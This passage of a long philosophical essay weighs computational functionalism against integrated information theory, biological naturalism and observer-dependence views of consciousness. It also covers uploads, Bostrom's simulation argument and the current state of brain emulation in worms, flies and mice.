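Bishop and Nasuto call the mechanistic account an important advance but deny that it makes computation independent of an observer. One of their arguments is that natural selection can favor a gate because it keeps an animal alive, but selection acts on the physical circuit and doesn't determine whether it computes AND or OR. They conclude that Kaplan and Craver's test can identify the best computational description of a brain, but that this description is still only an observer's representation of the brain.

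The gate does not support such a strong conclusion. Selection would not need to distinguish AND from OR, because both descriptions give the same voltages. An experience that depended on a gate like this one could depend on the pattern the descriptions share, in which one pair of inputs gives a different result from the other three. Ma and Kanai require any computational property that matters to consciousness to stay the same under this kind of renaming, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when someone swaps the x and y axes.

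In Bishop's example, a chess program can play against a person, or an artist can connect it to a strip of colored lights, where each lamp's color depends on the piece assigned to it. Bishop and Nasuto say that what the program is doing depends entirely on how people use it. That is plausible for playing chess, which is a human practice with rules and opponents. But the electrical changes inside the computer could be the same in both uses. A functionalist who thinks pain depends on a pattern of changes inside a system can agree that whether the program is playing chess depends on how people use it, but deny that this is true of pain.

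Bishop and Nasuto also make an argument about abstraction. If a relay and a microchip carry out the same computation, the computation must be a type that both belong to, rather than either device. They say that someone still has to decide which devices belong to that type. They make the same objection to Ma and Kanai's version of functionalism, since "the right causal organization" is also a type.

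This argument proves too much. "Power plant" is also a type, covering both gas and hydroelectric plants. People decided what the term covers, but that decision doesn't make the current flow. The argument also applies to Bishop and Nasuto's own theory, which ties consciousness to metabolism and self-maintenance. They say that each case of consciousness is identical to a particular physical process, and that the process may differ between organisms. But to say which processes qualify, they have to describe something those processes have in common, which is also a type.

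Bishop and Nasuto also discuss Ron Chrisley's suggestion that computation might be a necessary part of a larger set of conditions that together produce consciousness. He compares it to driving a McLaren in Formula One, which is not enough to win a race, though a particular victory may depend on it. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes alone would produce the effect, and that "computation" would only be a label for some of them. One could say the same of a generator, since its atoms do everything it does. Describing it as a generator is still useful because it helps an engineer predict which arrangements of atoms will deliver current and which changes would stop it. A computational description of a brain could be informative in the same way, if experiments showed that computational differences were the ones that mattered.

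### Many descriptions of one machine

Even electricity requires a choice of description. A voltage is a difference between two points, and engineers choose one of them as zero. A wire at 5 volts relative to the ground is at 0 volts relative to another wire at the same potential. This choice doesn't make electricity depend on engineers, because the current and the difference between any two points are the same whichever point they call zero. Ma and Kanai give the example of the heart, which a scientist can describe as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator. All three descriptions are true, and the heart exists regardless of which one the scientist uses.

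Computation seems to be plural in the same sense. A machine can carry out several computations at once, at different levels of detail, and people choose which to write down. How the machine behaves when someone interferes with it limits which descriptions are correct. This rules out descriptions that fit a rock only because someone invented a key for reading its states as a computation. What a computation is about may still depend on its users, as with the stock prices, so Searle and Lerchner could be right about meaning even if they are wrong about causal organization.

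Having many computations in one brain still causes a problem for computational functionalists, because they have to say which one determines the brain's experience. All of a brain's neurons except one also carry out a computation, almost the same as the whole brain's, and there are about 86 billion ways to leave out one neuron. If each of these overlapping systems runs a computation sufficient for a mind, one head might seem to contain billions of minds.

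Some theories offer a rule for choosing a level of detail. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself, counts only the level at which that power is greatest. Another measure, effective information, selects the level at which a scientist can learn most about what the system will do next by interfering with it. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that such rules can select different levels in the same system, but do not choose between the rules. A functionalist could also say that the billions of overlapping descriptions all refer to one mind, just as maps that draw a mountain's borders slightly differently can all show the same mountain.

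Theories that tie consciousness to living matter also face this problem, because a brain with one neuron left out is still living tissue. Bishop and Nasuto have a possible answer, since they attribute consciousness only to a whole organism whose parts continually produce and maintain one another. An organism's boundary doesn't depend on an observer, but they would still need to explain why experience follows that boundary and not the boundary of a system of signals within the organism.

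## Physical powers that a simulated brain might lack

The simulated power plant generates no electricity because it has no physical coil of wire turning in a magnetic field. Searle said that brains have causal powers that programs do not supply, but he did not identify them. The comparison between minds and electricity would be more persuasive if someone identified these powers. Kanai and Ma, who defend a computational theory, accept that a digital simulation might not be conscious if experience depended on electromagnetic fields, quantum processes or metabolic cycles. Other researchers have proposed that consciousness depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another, on the processes that keep an organism alive, or on the chemistry inside neurons.

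### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies an experience with a system's power to affect itself. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features they think every experience obviously has, such as unity. Someone who sees "HONEYMOON" printed across a page does not have one experience of "HONEY" and another of "MOON". Tononi and Koch then work out what a physical system would need for its experiences to have these features. For unity, they think the system must do something as a whole that its parts would not do separately.

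Two relays, A and B, illustrate this requirement. Each is either up or down, and at every step each moves to the position the other one just had:

A′ = B

B′ = A

Suppose relay A is now up and relay B is down. A must be down and B up at the next step, and the same must have been true at the previous step. The pair has four possible states, and its present state determines both the next state and the previous one. If someone cuts the wires between the relays, so that each moves at random, the present state no longer determines the next state or the previous one.

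Now suppose that each relay keeps its own position. The present state of the pair still determines its past and future, but separating the relays changes nothing, because neither affects the other. IIT's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of this power a system loses when divided in the least damaging way. Φ is therefore zero for this pair, but above zero for the relays that copy each other.

According to IIT, Φ measures the quantity of an experience, while the quality of the experience depends on what each part and combination of parts rules out about the system's past and future. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions a weaker version of the theory, in which the structure of these constraints corresponds to the experience but is not identical to it.

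Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ has an experience. Tononi and Koch describe five small groups of parts, each with a Φ of 0.19, that together form a system with a Φ of 0.03. Each group has a tiny amount of experience, and the larger system has none. Similarly, two people in conversation affect each other much less than the parts of each brain affect one another, so the pair has no experience of its own.

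The theory fits some facts about brains. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it become unsteady and slur their speech without complaining of any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. They also describe experiments in which a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while an EEG records the response. The response spreads widely and differs from place to place in conscious people, but stays local or becomes uniform in deep sleep or under anesthesia.

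These findings suggest that consciousness needs some kind of integration. They do not favor IIT over computational functionalism, because a brain whose regions have stopped exchanging signals has probably stopped running the relevant computation as well.

### A simulated star and a simulated brain

Tononi and Koch use IIT to give a new version of the simulation analogy. Mass bends space-time, but a computer simulating a giant star does not bend the space-time around it as the star would. They think a simulated brain likewise has only a simulated Φ.

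Tononi and Koch acknowledged that the computer itself is as real as a brain. It has its own Φ, just as it has its own mass, and someone could in principle calculate that Φ from its transistors. They suspected that it would be tiny. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so the computer would probably divide into many small systems with almost no experience, whatever program it was running.

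IIT therefore specifies a property that a simulated brain may lack, as Kanai and Ma ask their opponents to do, and this property does not require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. IIT is compatible with substrate independence but not with computational sufficiency. On this theory, a patient whose neurons had all been replaced by suitably connected chips could be conscious, but merging the chips into one conventional processor would end the patient's experience.

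In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared a small network of logic gates with a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and can therefore simulate different networks. The network has four gates and the computer has 117, according to an earlier description of the construction in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). The computer reproduces the network's function completely, but the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. Findlay and colleagues also show that this holds whatever the simulated network does.

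*Only what exists can cause* uses dominoes to explain how two systems can match without sharing causes. If one push starts two identical rows, the fall of a domino in the first row predicts the next fall in both rows but causes only the one in its own row. The network of gates and the computer simulating it also match step by step, but the gates act directly on one another, while the corresponding values in the computer pass through memory and shared circuits.

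The example shows what IIT implies about computers, but it is not evidence that IIT is true. A functionalist can accept every calculation and still deny that Φ measures experience. Even if all experience is unified, its unity might come from how the brain combines information rather than from how difficult its hardware is to divide.

IIT also has consequences that many people will find hard to accept. Tononi and Koch say that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory would have a trace of experience. *Only what exists can cause* holds that rocks, bodies and the individual neurons in a conscious brain exist only relative to conscious beings. These consequences don't refute the theory, but they mean the evidence for it would have to be strong.

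*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on the gradual replacement of neurons to criticize the anti-functionalist side of IIT. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with simulated ones, run on a conventional computer that communicated with the rest of her brain by radio. She would keep describing bright colors, although IIT implies that her experience would eventually disappear.

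Supporters of IIT can answer Chalmers's version of this argument by rejecting his claim that experience could not stop suddenly. In a related case, Tononi and Koch predict that experience would change suddenly if doctors gradually weakened the roughly 200 million fibers connecting the two halves of the brain. At some point, a minimal further change would split one experience into two, because each half would then have a higher Φ than the whole. Replacing a single neuron could have an equally large effect if it changed which system had the highest Φ.

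### The unfolding argument

An engineer can unfold any network, as with Kanai and Ma's two-variable machine, for a fixed number of steps. Unfolding replaces the network's feedback with a new copy of every part for each step. At one step per millisecond, an unfolded version of the brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 86 trillion parts to cover one second.

Tononi and Koch accept that a network without feedback could behave just as we do, within such a time limit. Its Φ would still be zero, because signals never return to affect earlier parts of the network. They call it a "perfect" zombie, a system that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience.

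In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues treat this as a reason to reject IIT and similar theories. Their reasoning has four main steps:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or otherwise do.
2. For any system with feedback, there could be one without feedback that responds identically.
3. Experiments based on those responses therefore cannot show that only one of the two systems is conscious.
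4. Examining the systems' internal structure cannot show it either, because scientists are still trying to find out which structures matter.

They conclude that such a theory is false if the unfolded system is conscious, and untestable if its supporters insist that the system is not conscious. For example, people with unfolded brains would say they saw red when shown something red, and would report no experience after dreamless sleep. A scientist who studied only these people would find that reports of experience always came from systems with a Φ of zero.

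*What we are is more than what we do* replies that consciousness is a matter of what a system is, so functional tests alone cannot detect it. Tononi and Koch propose testing IIT first where we are most confident about consciousness. A researcher could check whether Φ collapses when she is under anesthesia, then study other healthy people, and then monkeys trained to report what they see. If the theory kept passing these tests, she could apply it to machines.

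That is a sensible way to test a theory, but it does not fully answer the objection. Living brains with a high Φ also process information in ways that unconscious brains do not, so successful predictions about living brains would support some computational theories too. However, the unfolding argument does not show that an unfolded brain would be conscious, because reports identical to the original brain's would not prove that it has experiences or that it lacks them.

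The argument also challenges functionalists who think internal organization matters. Kanai and Ma's earlier theory, canonical functionalism, defined each state of a system by the outputs it would give to every possible series of later inputs, so it treated an unfolded circuit or a complete lookup table as equivalent to the original machine. They now think this definition leaves out internal mechanisms that are likely to matter for consciousness. But matching reports cannot confirm their new view, just as they cannot confirm IIT.

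Tononi and Koch say IIT predicts that a nearly silent cortex could still support an experience if its neurons were able to fire, but that disabling the same neurons with a drug would end it. This distinguishes IIT from theories that tie experience to the signals neurons actually send, but not clearly from Chalmers's functionalism, which also takes into account what each part would have done. The prediction would be hard to test because, if the neurons stayed silent in both cases, they would send the same signals to memory, and the person would probably give the same report afterwards.

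IIT would gain an advantage over computational theories if the physical connections in people's brains predicted details of their experience that no computational model could, such as which shapes look alike to a particular person. This would be indirect evidence about computers, because it would come from people whose reports we already have reason to trust.

### Metabolism and self-maintenance

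Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In *The illusion of conscious AI*, he says brains have no clean division between "mindware" and "wetware" like the one between a computer's software and hardware. Neurons change as they work, and each is a living cell that also has to feed and repair itself. If nobody can separate what a brain does from the material that does it, there may be no program for a computer to copy.

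This point weakens the case for computer minds but does not show that they are impossible. Even if a brain's activity is hard to separate from its material, another material might still reproduce the parts of that activity that matter. Seth therefore also proposes an account of what consciousness is for and where it comes from.

*Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* explains that Seth connects consciousness with the way a body continually models itself as a living system. A brain monitors the heart, blood and gut, and acts in advance to keep them within the limits an animal can survive. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food before it runs out of energy. On Seth's account, feelings like hunger are part of this regulation. The need to stay alive extends to individual cells, which must constantly rebuild their membranes and proteins.

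Power plants also do a little to keep themselves going. A gas plant uses some of its own current to run the pumps that supply its boiler, so if the generator fails and no outside current is available, the pumps stop. In a simulation of the plant, the simulated pumps would stop too, but the computer would keep running because its power comes from elsewhere. Likewise, a simulated animal could starve without affecting the computer. On Seth's view, this might matter to consciousness because the computer is not regulating anything it needs to survive.

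A robot could have more at stake if it would stop for good unless its program found a charging point and replaced worn parts. The program would then help to maintain the machine that runs it, although no part of the machine is alive. This robot might at least partly meet the requirement for consciousness if that requirement is self-maintenance. If consciousness requires living cells, Seth needs to explain what they add. He does not rule out every artificial system, and suggests that increasingly brainlike "neuromorphic" hardware might make machine consciousness more plausible.

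Kanai and Ma can accommodate much of what Seth says about the body. They hold that a simulation can be conscious only if it preserves the relevant boundary between an agent, its body and the world. If regulating a body matters because of how it organizes the brain, engineers could simulate the body and its surroundings too. Seth could answer that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, just as a simulated generator doesn't light any streets, but he would still need to show that feeling depends on real metabolism.

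The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes its author's hope that Seth's article would offer powerful new considerations. The article did not greatly change the blogger's view, partly because some of the points in favor of biological naturalism were already familiar. This is one reader's judgment, but the case for biological naturalism does have a gap. All the conscious beings we know of are alive, but they also all have nervous systems that process information, so these examples cannot show which feature is necessary for consciousness.

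Life alone does not seem to be enough for consciousness, since a brain in dreamless sleep is alive. Seth can accept this and say that life is only a necessary condition. He would have better evidence for that claim if the presence and intensity of people's experiences followed bodily regulation more closely than they followed any measure of information processing. For example, researchers could look for two anesthetics that disrupt communication between brain regions equally, where only one also affects cell metabolism. If only that drug removed experience, computational functionalists would have to explain why the other did not.

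### Computation that needs the right chemistry

Ned Block makes a narrower suggestion than Seth does. According to *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine*, Block thinks that even if we describe consciousness in computational terms, it may require particular biological mechanisms to carry out the computation. One candidate is electrochemical processing. An impulse travels along a neuron as an electrical change, and the neuron usually passes the signal on by releasing a chemical.

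The safety system in the power plant shows how a mechanism can matter without appearing in the rules. In a relay, current in a coil creates a magnetic pull that moves a metal arm. A microchip can follow the same rules without a coil or an arm. The rules don't include magnetism, but the relay version depends on it. Experience might similarly depend on the electrochemistry that carries out the brain's computation. Experience would then not be a by-product with no effects, because the electrochemistry makes one neuron affect the next.

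Block's view is consistent with electrochemical signaling in unconscious parts of the nervous system, since those parts may lack the right computation. A functionalist can object that the electrochemical condition is unnecessary, because the computation already accounts for everything a brain does. But this appeal to simplicity is weak. All the brains we know to be conscious use electrochemical signals, so dropping the condition also requires an assumption about cases nobody has observed.

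Chalmers's replacement argument is a stronger objection to Block's suggestion, but Block rejects the argument's assumption that a rational person could not be badly mistaken about their own experience. Evidence for Block's suggestion would have to come from a pattern across many cases. For instance, it would support his suggestion if drugs that removed consciousness all interfered with one chemical mechanism, and drugs that disrupted the brain's computation just as much in other ways did not remove it.

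### Half a gigawatt for one brain

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy requirements undermine substrate independence. He sketches the argument in four steps:

1. Any physical system that processes information depends on energy to do it.
2. The system's use of energy depends on what it is made of.
3. So the way it processes information also depends on what it is made of.
4. Minds and computations are therefore not independent of their substrates.

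For Thagard, one thing depends on another if changes in the second cause important changes in the first. He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, since dependence may not carry over from one step to the next. He says his actual conclusion is only that substrate independence fails in some important cases.

Much of Thagard's evidence comes from biology. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses around 20 percent of its energy. He follows researchers who think that our ancestors could support larger brains only after cooking made food easier to digest. An animal also has to process information fast enough to find food and avoid predators, and faster processing uses more energy.

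Computers use far more energy than brains for comparable work. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites Eliasmith and Stewart's estimate that conventional computers of the time would need half a gigawatt to run an artificial neural network as large as a human brain. That is about 25 million times what a living brain uses.

Thagard thinks these differences also undermine the two main arguments for substrate independence. Turing machines have an endless tape and no power supply, so we can learn little about physical machines from what they can compute. Replacing neurons with chips would raise problems of space, timing and energy. He compares this to artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, but decades later they still used artificial hearts only as temporary replacements.

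These are good reasons to doubt that every material could make a practical brain. Thagard argues that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile, and use too much energy, to be useful. But an impractical system might still be capable of having a mind. A diesel generator may be an expensive way to produce electricity, but its current will still boil a kettle. Similarly, if computation were enough for pain, a computer running the right computation would feel pain even if it used half a gigawatt of power.

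The energy a simulated brain would need also depends on the design of the computer. IBM's TrueNorth chip, another of Thagard's examples, has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 86,000 of these chips, which would use about 6 kilowatts, less than the 10 kilowatts used by the computer that simulates the power plant. This comparison favors the chips, because their neurons are much simpler than living ones and the figure leaves out the connections between chips. Still, it suggests that much of the difference in energy use comes from the design of conventional computers, not from silicon itself.

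Thagard also makes a stronger suggestion, that because proposed mechanisms of consciousness use a lot of energy, they might depend on the particular kind that brains use. This does not follow, because a process can need a lot of energy without needing a particular kind. Thagard adds that simulated thinking may lack consciousness just as simulated ocean waves are not wet, but this repeats the analogy that his argument was supposed to strengthen.

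People remain conscious during a long fast, when the brain gets much of its energy from ketone bodies, which the liver makes from fat, instead of from glucose. This counts against one version of the stronger suggestion, because experience does not seem to depend on glucose as the brain's main fuel. However, neurons use both fuels to make ATP, so the example does not show that a brain powered by mains electricity could be conscious.

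Measurements of energy use and speed could support Thagard's practical claim. His stronger suggestion needs evidence that experience varies with the kind of energy a system uses, even when its information processing stays the same.

### Testing theories when the reports match

The theories also disagree about systems other than ordinary computers. The table compares what they imply about three systems that respond to everything as a particular person would.

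| System | Computational functionalism | Integrated information theory | Seth's and Block's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional computer simulating the person's brain | Conscious if it runs the right computation | Next to no experience | Probably not conscious |
| Electronic parts physically connected like the person's neurons | Conscious if they run the right computation | Could be conscious | Probably not conscious, though Seth leaves room for some brainlike hardware |
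| Living neurons connected without feedback | Depends on whether the internal steps matter | Not conscious | Might be conscious |

These systems would all give the same answer if asked about a toothache, so their answers would not show which theory was right.

Tononi, Seth and Block all doubt that the computers people use now are conscious. In a joint 2026 comment in *Nature* on artificial intelligence, they consider consciousness "extraordinarily unlikely" in digital, silicon-based systems and call computational functionalism "fatally flawed" (quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?*, 2026). Their agreement is less informative than it may seem because their reasons differ. Evidence that experience requires living cells would count against Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which allows for conscious silicon.

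These theories are all hard to test against functionalism. If metabolism, electrochemistry or Φ affects how a brain responds, functionalists can say that an adequate simulation must include the effect, and count it as part of the computation. If the property matters to experience but makes no difference to any response, a person who lost it would say exactly what they would have said otherwise, so their reports could not reveal the loss. A scientist who removed the property from her own brain would learn no more, because if her memory and judgment were preserved, she would conclude that nothing had changed.

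In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that any answer to whether machines can be conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence, and that supporters of biological and functional theories both overestimate what the evidence shows. He recommends agnosticism. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) likewise considers the direct question of whether AI systems can be conscious intractable for now, partly because scientists have not agreed on a theory of consciousness.

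It is reasonable to be agnostic about whether a computer that perfectly simulates a brain has experiences, but experiments on people can make some theories more credible than others. Sleep, anesthesia and brain injury change computation, physical integration and metabolism by different amounts. If one of these matched changes in people's experiences much more closely than the others, that would favor the theory based on it. The evidence would depend on people's reports, but only in cases where most researchers already trust them.

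Applying the winning theory to a computer would then require a large extrapolation. Tononi and Koch defend such extrapolation by pointing to black holes, which physicists inferred from general relativity before they had observational evidence. Astronomers could later look for a black hole's effects on nearby stars and gas. It is hard to think of a comparable observation that would show whether a simulated brain felt pain, because the simulation would complain of a toothache either way.

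## Uploads and simulated people

A simulation that complains of a toothache could be a copy of a real person or an invented one. Suppose a disease is slowly destroying a woman's neurons. Surgeons might replace them one at a time with electronic devices, each acting directly on its neighbors, until no living neurons remained. Or technicians might scan her brain and run the copy on a conventional computer. That upload could control a robot in her old house or have a simulated body in a simulated town. The town might also have residents whom programmers invented, with memories of childhoods that never happened.

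The table shows what four views imply about each case. The observer-dependence view is Searle's and Lerchner's claim that a machine computes only under somebody's interpretation.

| Case | Computational functionalism | Biological naturalism | Integrated information theory | Observer-dependence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain of electronic devices | Conscious if the devices keep the relevant computation | Probably not conscious, unless the devices also have the brain's causal powers | Could be conscious, because the devices physically affect one another as the neurons did | Could be conscious, but only because of the devices' physical makeup |
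| Upload controlling a robot | Conscious if the computer runs the brain's computation | Probably not conscious, because neither computer nor robot is alive | Next to no experience, because of how the computer's circuits connect | Not conscious by running a program, and sensors only add more numbers to interpret |
| Upload in a simulated town | Conscious if it runs the same computation, since simulated senses can send the same signals | Probably not conscious, because a simulated body keeps nothing alive | Next to no experience, for the same reason | Not conscious by running a program, and the town also depends on interpretation |
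| Invented resident | Conscious if the program has the right organization, whatever its history | Probably not conscious, for the same reason | Next to no experience, for the same reason | Not conscious by running a program, for the same reason |

A robot body makes little difference to these answers, though Seth's view leaves some room for a robot that has to keep itself running. A robot that technicians maintain would not meet that condition.

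The copied and invented people differ mainly in the evidence for their consciousness. A functionalist has good reason to expect experience in an accurate copy of the woman's brain, because its organization came from someone who had experiences. An invented resident might have an equally rich organization, or a few lines of code might make it wince and groan.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" more narrowly than most philosophers do. It calls a model a simulation if it only has to match a system's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would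 recall the event or report that it had no such memory.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

We might be simulated people ourselves. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001, published in a journal in 2003), Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, almost no civilization that can run such simulations runs many of them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

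The argument starts from how little of a future computer's capacity such simulations might use. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that simulating the whole mental history of humanity would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations. A computer the size of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to run all of that history in less than a ten-millionth of a second.

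Let p be the fraction of civilizations that reach this stage, i the fraction of those that run simulations of their ancestors, and n the average number that each of them runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, then in simplified notation the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

F = (p × i × n) / (p × i × n + 1).

Suppose that civilizations interested in simulating their ancestors run an enormous number of these simulations. Almost all people with experiences like ours would then be simulated, unless only a tiny fraction of civilizations become able to run the simulations or only a tiny fraction of those are interested in doing so. Simulated people could not tell that they were simulated, so Bostrom thinks each of us should treat the fraction of people who are simulated as our own probability of being simulated.

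F counts only people who have experiences, so if simulated people feel nothing, none of them belongs in the count, however many simulations there are. Bostrom deals with this at the start by assuming substrate independence, writing that "we shall take it as a given here".

Despite the name "substrate independence", he assumes computational sufficiency: a computer would in fact have experiences if it reproduced the structure of a brain's computation in fine enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron. To keep the assumption as weak as he can, he does not claim that it is a necessary truth or that behaving like a human being would be enough. He says the assumption is widely accepted, though Searle denies it.

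### When the assumption is only probable

To take invented figures, suppose one civilization in ten reaches the necessary stage, one in ten of those simulates its ancestors, and each civilization that does so runs 1,000 simulations. Then p × i × n is 10, so there are ten simulated histories for every real one, and F is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

That figure takes computational sufficiency for granted. Someone who gives it a probability of 60 percent, and thinks it has no bearing on the other figures, should multiply:

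0.60 × 0.91 ≈ 0.55.

For someone who sees only a 20 percent chance that simulated people have experiences, the probability of being simulated is about 18 percent. Running a billion simulations instead of 1,000 would raise this to almost 20 percent but no further. Bostrom's three possibilities therefore become four, with the fourth being that simulated people have no experiences.

This calculation assumes that our own existence is no evidence about how many conscious people there are. Some philosophers think we should favor hypotheses on which more people like us exist. This rule gives extra weight to computational sufficiency, which implies eleven conscious populations for every one that would exist otherwise. The person who began at 20 percent would then have about a 67 percent probability of being simulated. Bostrom has argued against this rule elsewhere, and it has the odd result that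 someone could become more confident that computers can be conscious without learning anything about computers or brains.

Substrate independence may also come in degrees. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) applies his doubts about modeling the brain's electrical rhythms in a program to arguments like this one. If experience needs a physical version of those rhythms, simulated minds need special hardware. He points out that simulated minds are cheap only if ordinary software can be conscious. If the expense reduced the number of simulations in the example from 1,000 to one, F would fall from 91 percent to about 1 percent.

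Godfrey-Smith also doubts that anyone would have a good reason to simulate whole populations and deceive them about it. He reports that Chalmers gives such scenarios a probability of about 25 percent. Neither the doubt nor the estimate is evidence about whether simulated people would be conscious, because Bostrom assumes in his argument that they would be and offers no new support for that assumption.

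### A brain on paper

If the right computation is enough for a mind, a clerk with a pencil could produce one. Technicians give him the scan of the woman's brain as a list of numbers, along with the rules for updating them. He works out how the sound of the question "Are you in pain?" would affect her simulated ears, then calculates the state of every neuron moment by moment. Eventually his figures show her mouth forming the words "Yes, my tooth hurts."

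If each second of brain activity takes 10¹⁶ operations, the clerk, doing one operation a second, would need more than 300 million years to compute one second of her life. The objection is that this arithmetic would not make anybody's tooth hurt, so a computer going through the same steps faster would not either.

This objection differs from the Chinese Room because it does not depend on what the person carrying out the steps understands. A functionalist can agree that the clerk feels no toothache but say that the woman simulated on paper does, and the objection relies on that second claim being hard to believe.

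One reply is that we misjudge the scale when we picture a clerk at a desk with a few sheets of paper. If he fits fifty operations on a page, one second of the woman's life fills a stack about fifty times as tall as the distance to the Moon. If the process ran fast enough for us to talk with her, the clerk would move too fast to see, and streams of paper would split and join all around us. It would no longer be obvious that only arithmetic was going on. As with Block's nation of telephone callers, this gives us a reason to distrust our first reaction, without giving any support to the idea that the paper is in pain.

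The slowness alone is not a good objection, because if everything in a process slows down by the same factor, the events keep their order and relative timing. But the clerk's work also loses the simultaneity of brain activity. Many neurons in a living brain act at the same moment, and Godfrey-Smith thinks a neuron's exact timing determines which group of cells it is working with. The clerk calculates one neuron at a time, so neurons that fire together in the woman's brain only have the same time written next to them on paper. A conventional computer has the same limitation to the extent that it works sequentially.

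A functionalist could also reply that the clerk doesn't implement the computation, because the causal links between one state and the next are too weak. In a computer, a high voltage on a wire forces the next switch to change, whereas the clerk has to notice a pencil mark and decide to go on. He might get bored, misread a digit or die, and no real person could be relied on for 10¹⁶ steps.

That is a fair point about clerks, but a tireless machine could do the same job with a camera and a pen, and each mark would then reliably cause later marks. The machine would be a slow computer that used paper for its memory. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that the clerk's work could produce a toothache will probably find it no easier to believe that the machine's could.

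Functionalists who care only about the pattern of causes can accept that there would be a toothache, spread over millions of years. Kanai and Ma's stricter account leaves room for doubt, because it is unclear whether marks scattered across so many pages are parts of one system as neurons are. Biological naturalists and supporters of integrated information theory can say the paper calculation produces no pain, as they would of a conventional computer. For Searle and Lerchner, the clerk is an especially clear case, since his marks are numbers only to someone who can read them.

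Functionalists who think the computer is conscious but the clerk's paper is not hold the most difficult position. The difference in speed doesn't justify treating the two differently, and both send every change through a shared processor and a memory. These functionalists would have to name another difference and explain why it matters to pain.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody could give the clerk the numbers he needs. The table summarizes the position that Zanichelli and colleagues described in October 2025.

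| Animal | Activity measured | Wiring mapped | What models reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons | About half of its neurons at once | About ten complete maps of its brain or main nerve tissue | Crawling, and a zigzag path guided by simple sensing |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80 percent of the brain | Images of whole brains, with tracing unfinished | Responses to moving scenery, and activity in a circuit that controls the eyes |
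| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete adult brains, and in one male the nerve cord too | Circuit activity for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, or 1 percent of the brain | A cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Activity in pieces of cortex, but not a whole animal's behavior |
| Human | Very small regions, in patients | About a cubic millimeter of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | No one's behavior, though simplified models of similar size have run as hardware tests |

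The recordings are also less complete than they look. The usual method detects calcium, which enters a neuron when it is active, and typically takes one to thirty readings a second, too few to catch individual impulses in many neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart.

A wiring map does not make up for the missing recordings. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as predicted from the wiring, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside their synapses. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 but still can't reproduce the worm's full range of behavior.

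The best-known recent attempt to emulate a whole brain used the fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems said in 2026 that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In the company's video, the virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats.

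Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what produced this behavior. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the model calculates how activity spreads. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands toward the body, such as two that control turning and one that controls forward speed. These readings adjust separate programs that engineers had already trained to imitate a walking fly. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

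The brain model influences when the fly turns, but the trained controllers determine how it moves its legs. The company's researchers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They use only a few of more than 1,000 such neurons, and they call the visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The model also largely leaves out learning, hormones and hunger. It doesn't include the nerve cord, although The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, in which local circuits throughout the nervous system coordinate behavior.

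Later that year, amateurs used a new map of a male fly's nervous system to make virtual flies play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) responded that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay. The brain model Eon used gives every neuron the same properties and multiplies every connection count by the same constant. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that it had trained too heavily on one song and made little use of what the fly saw.

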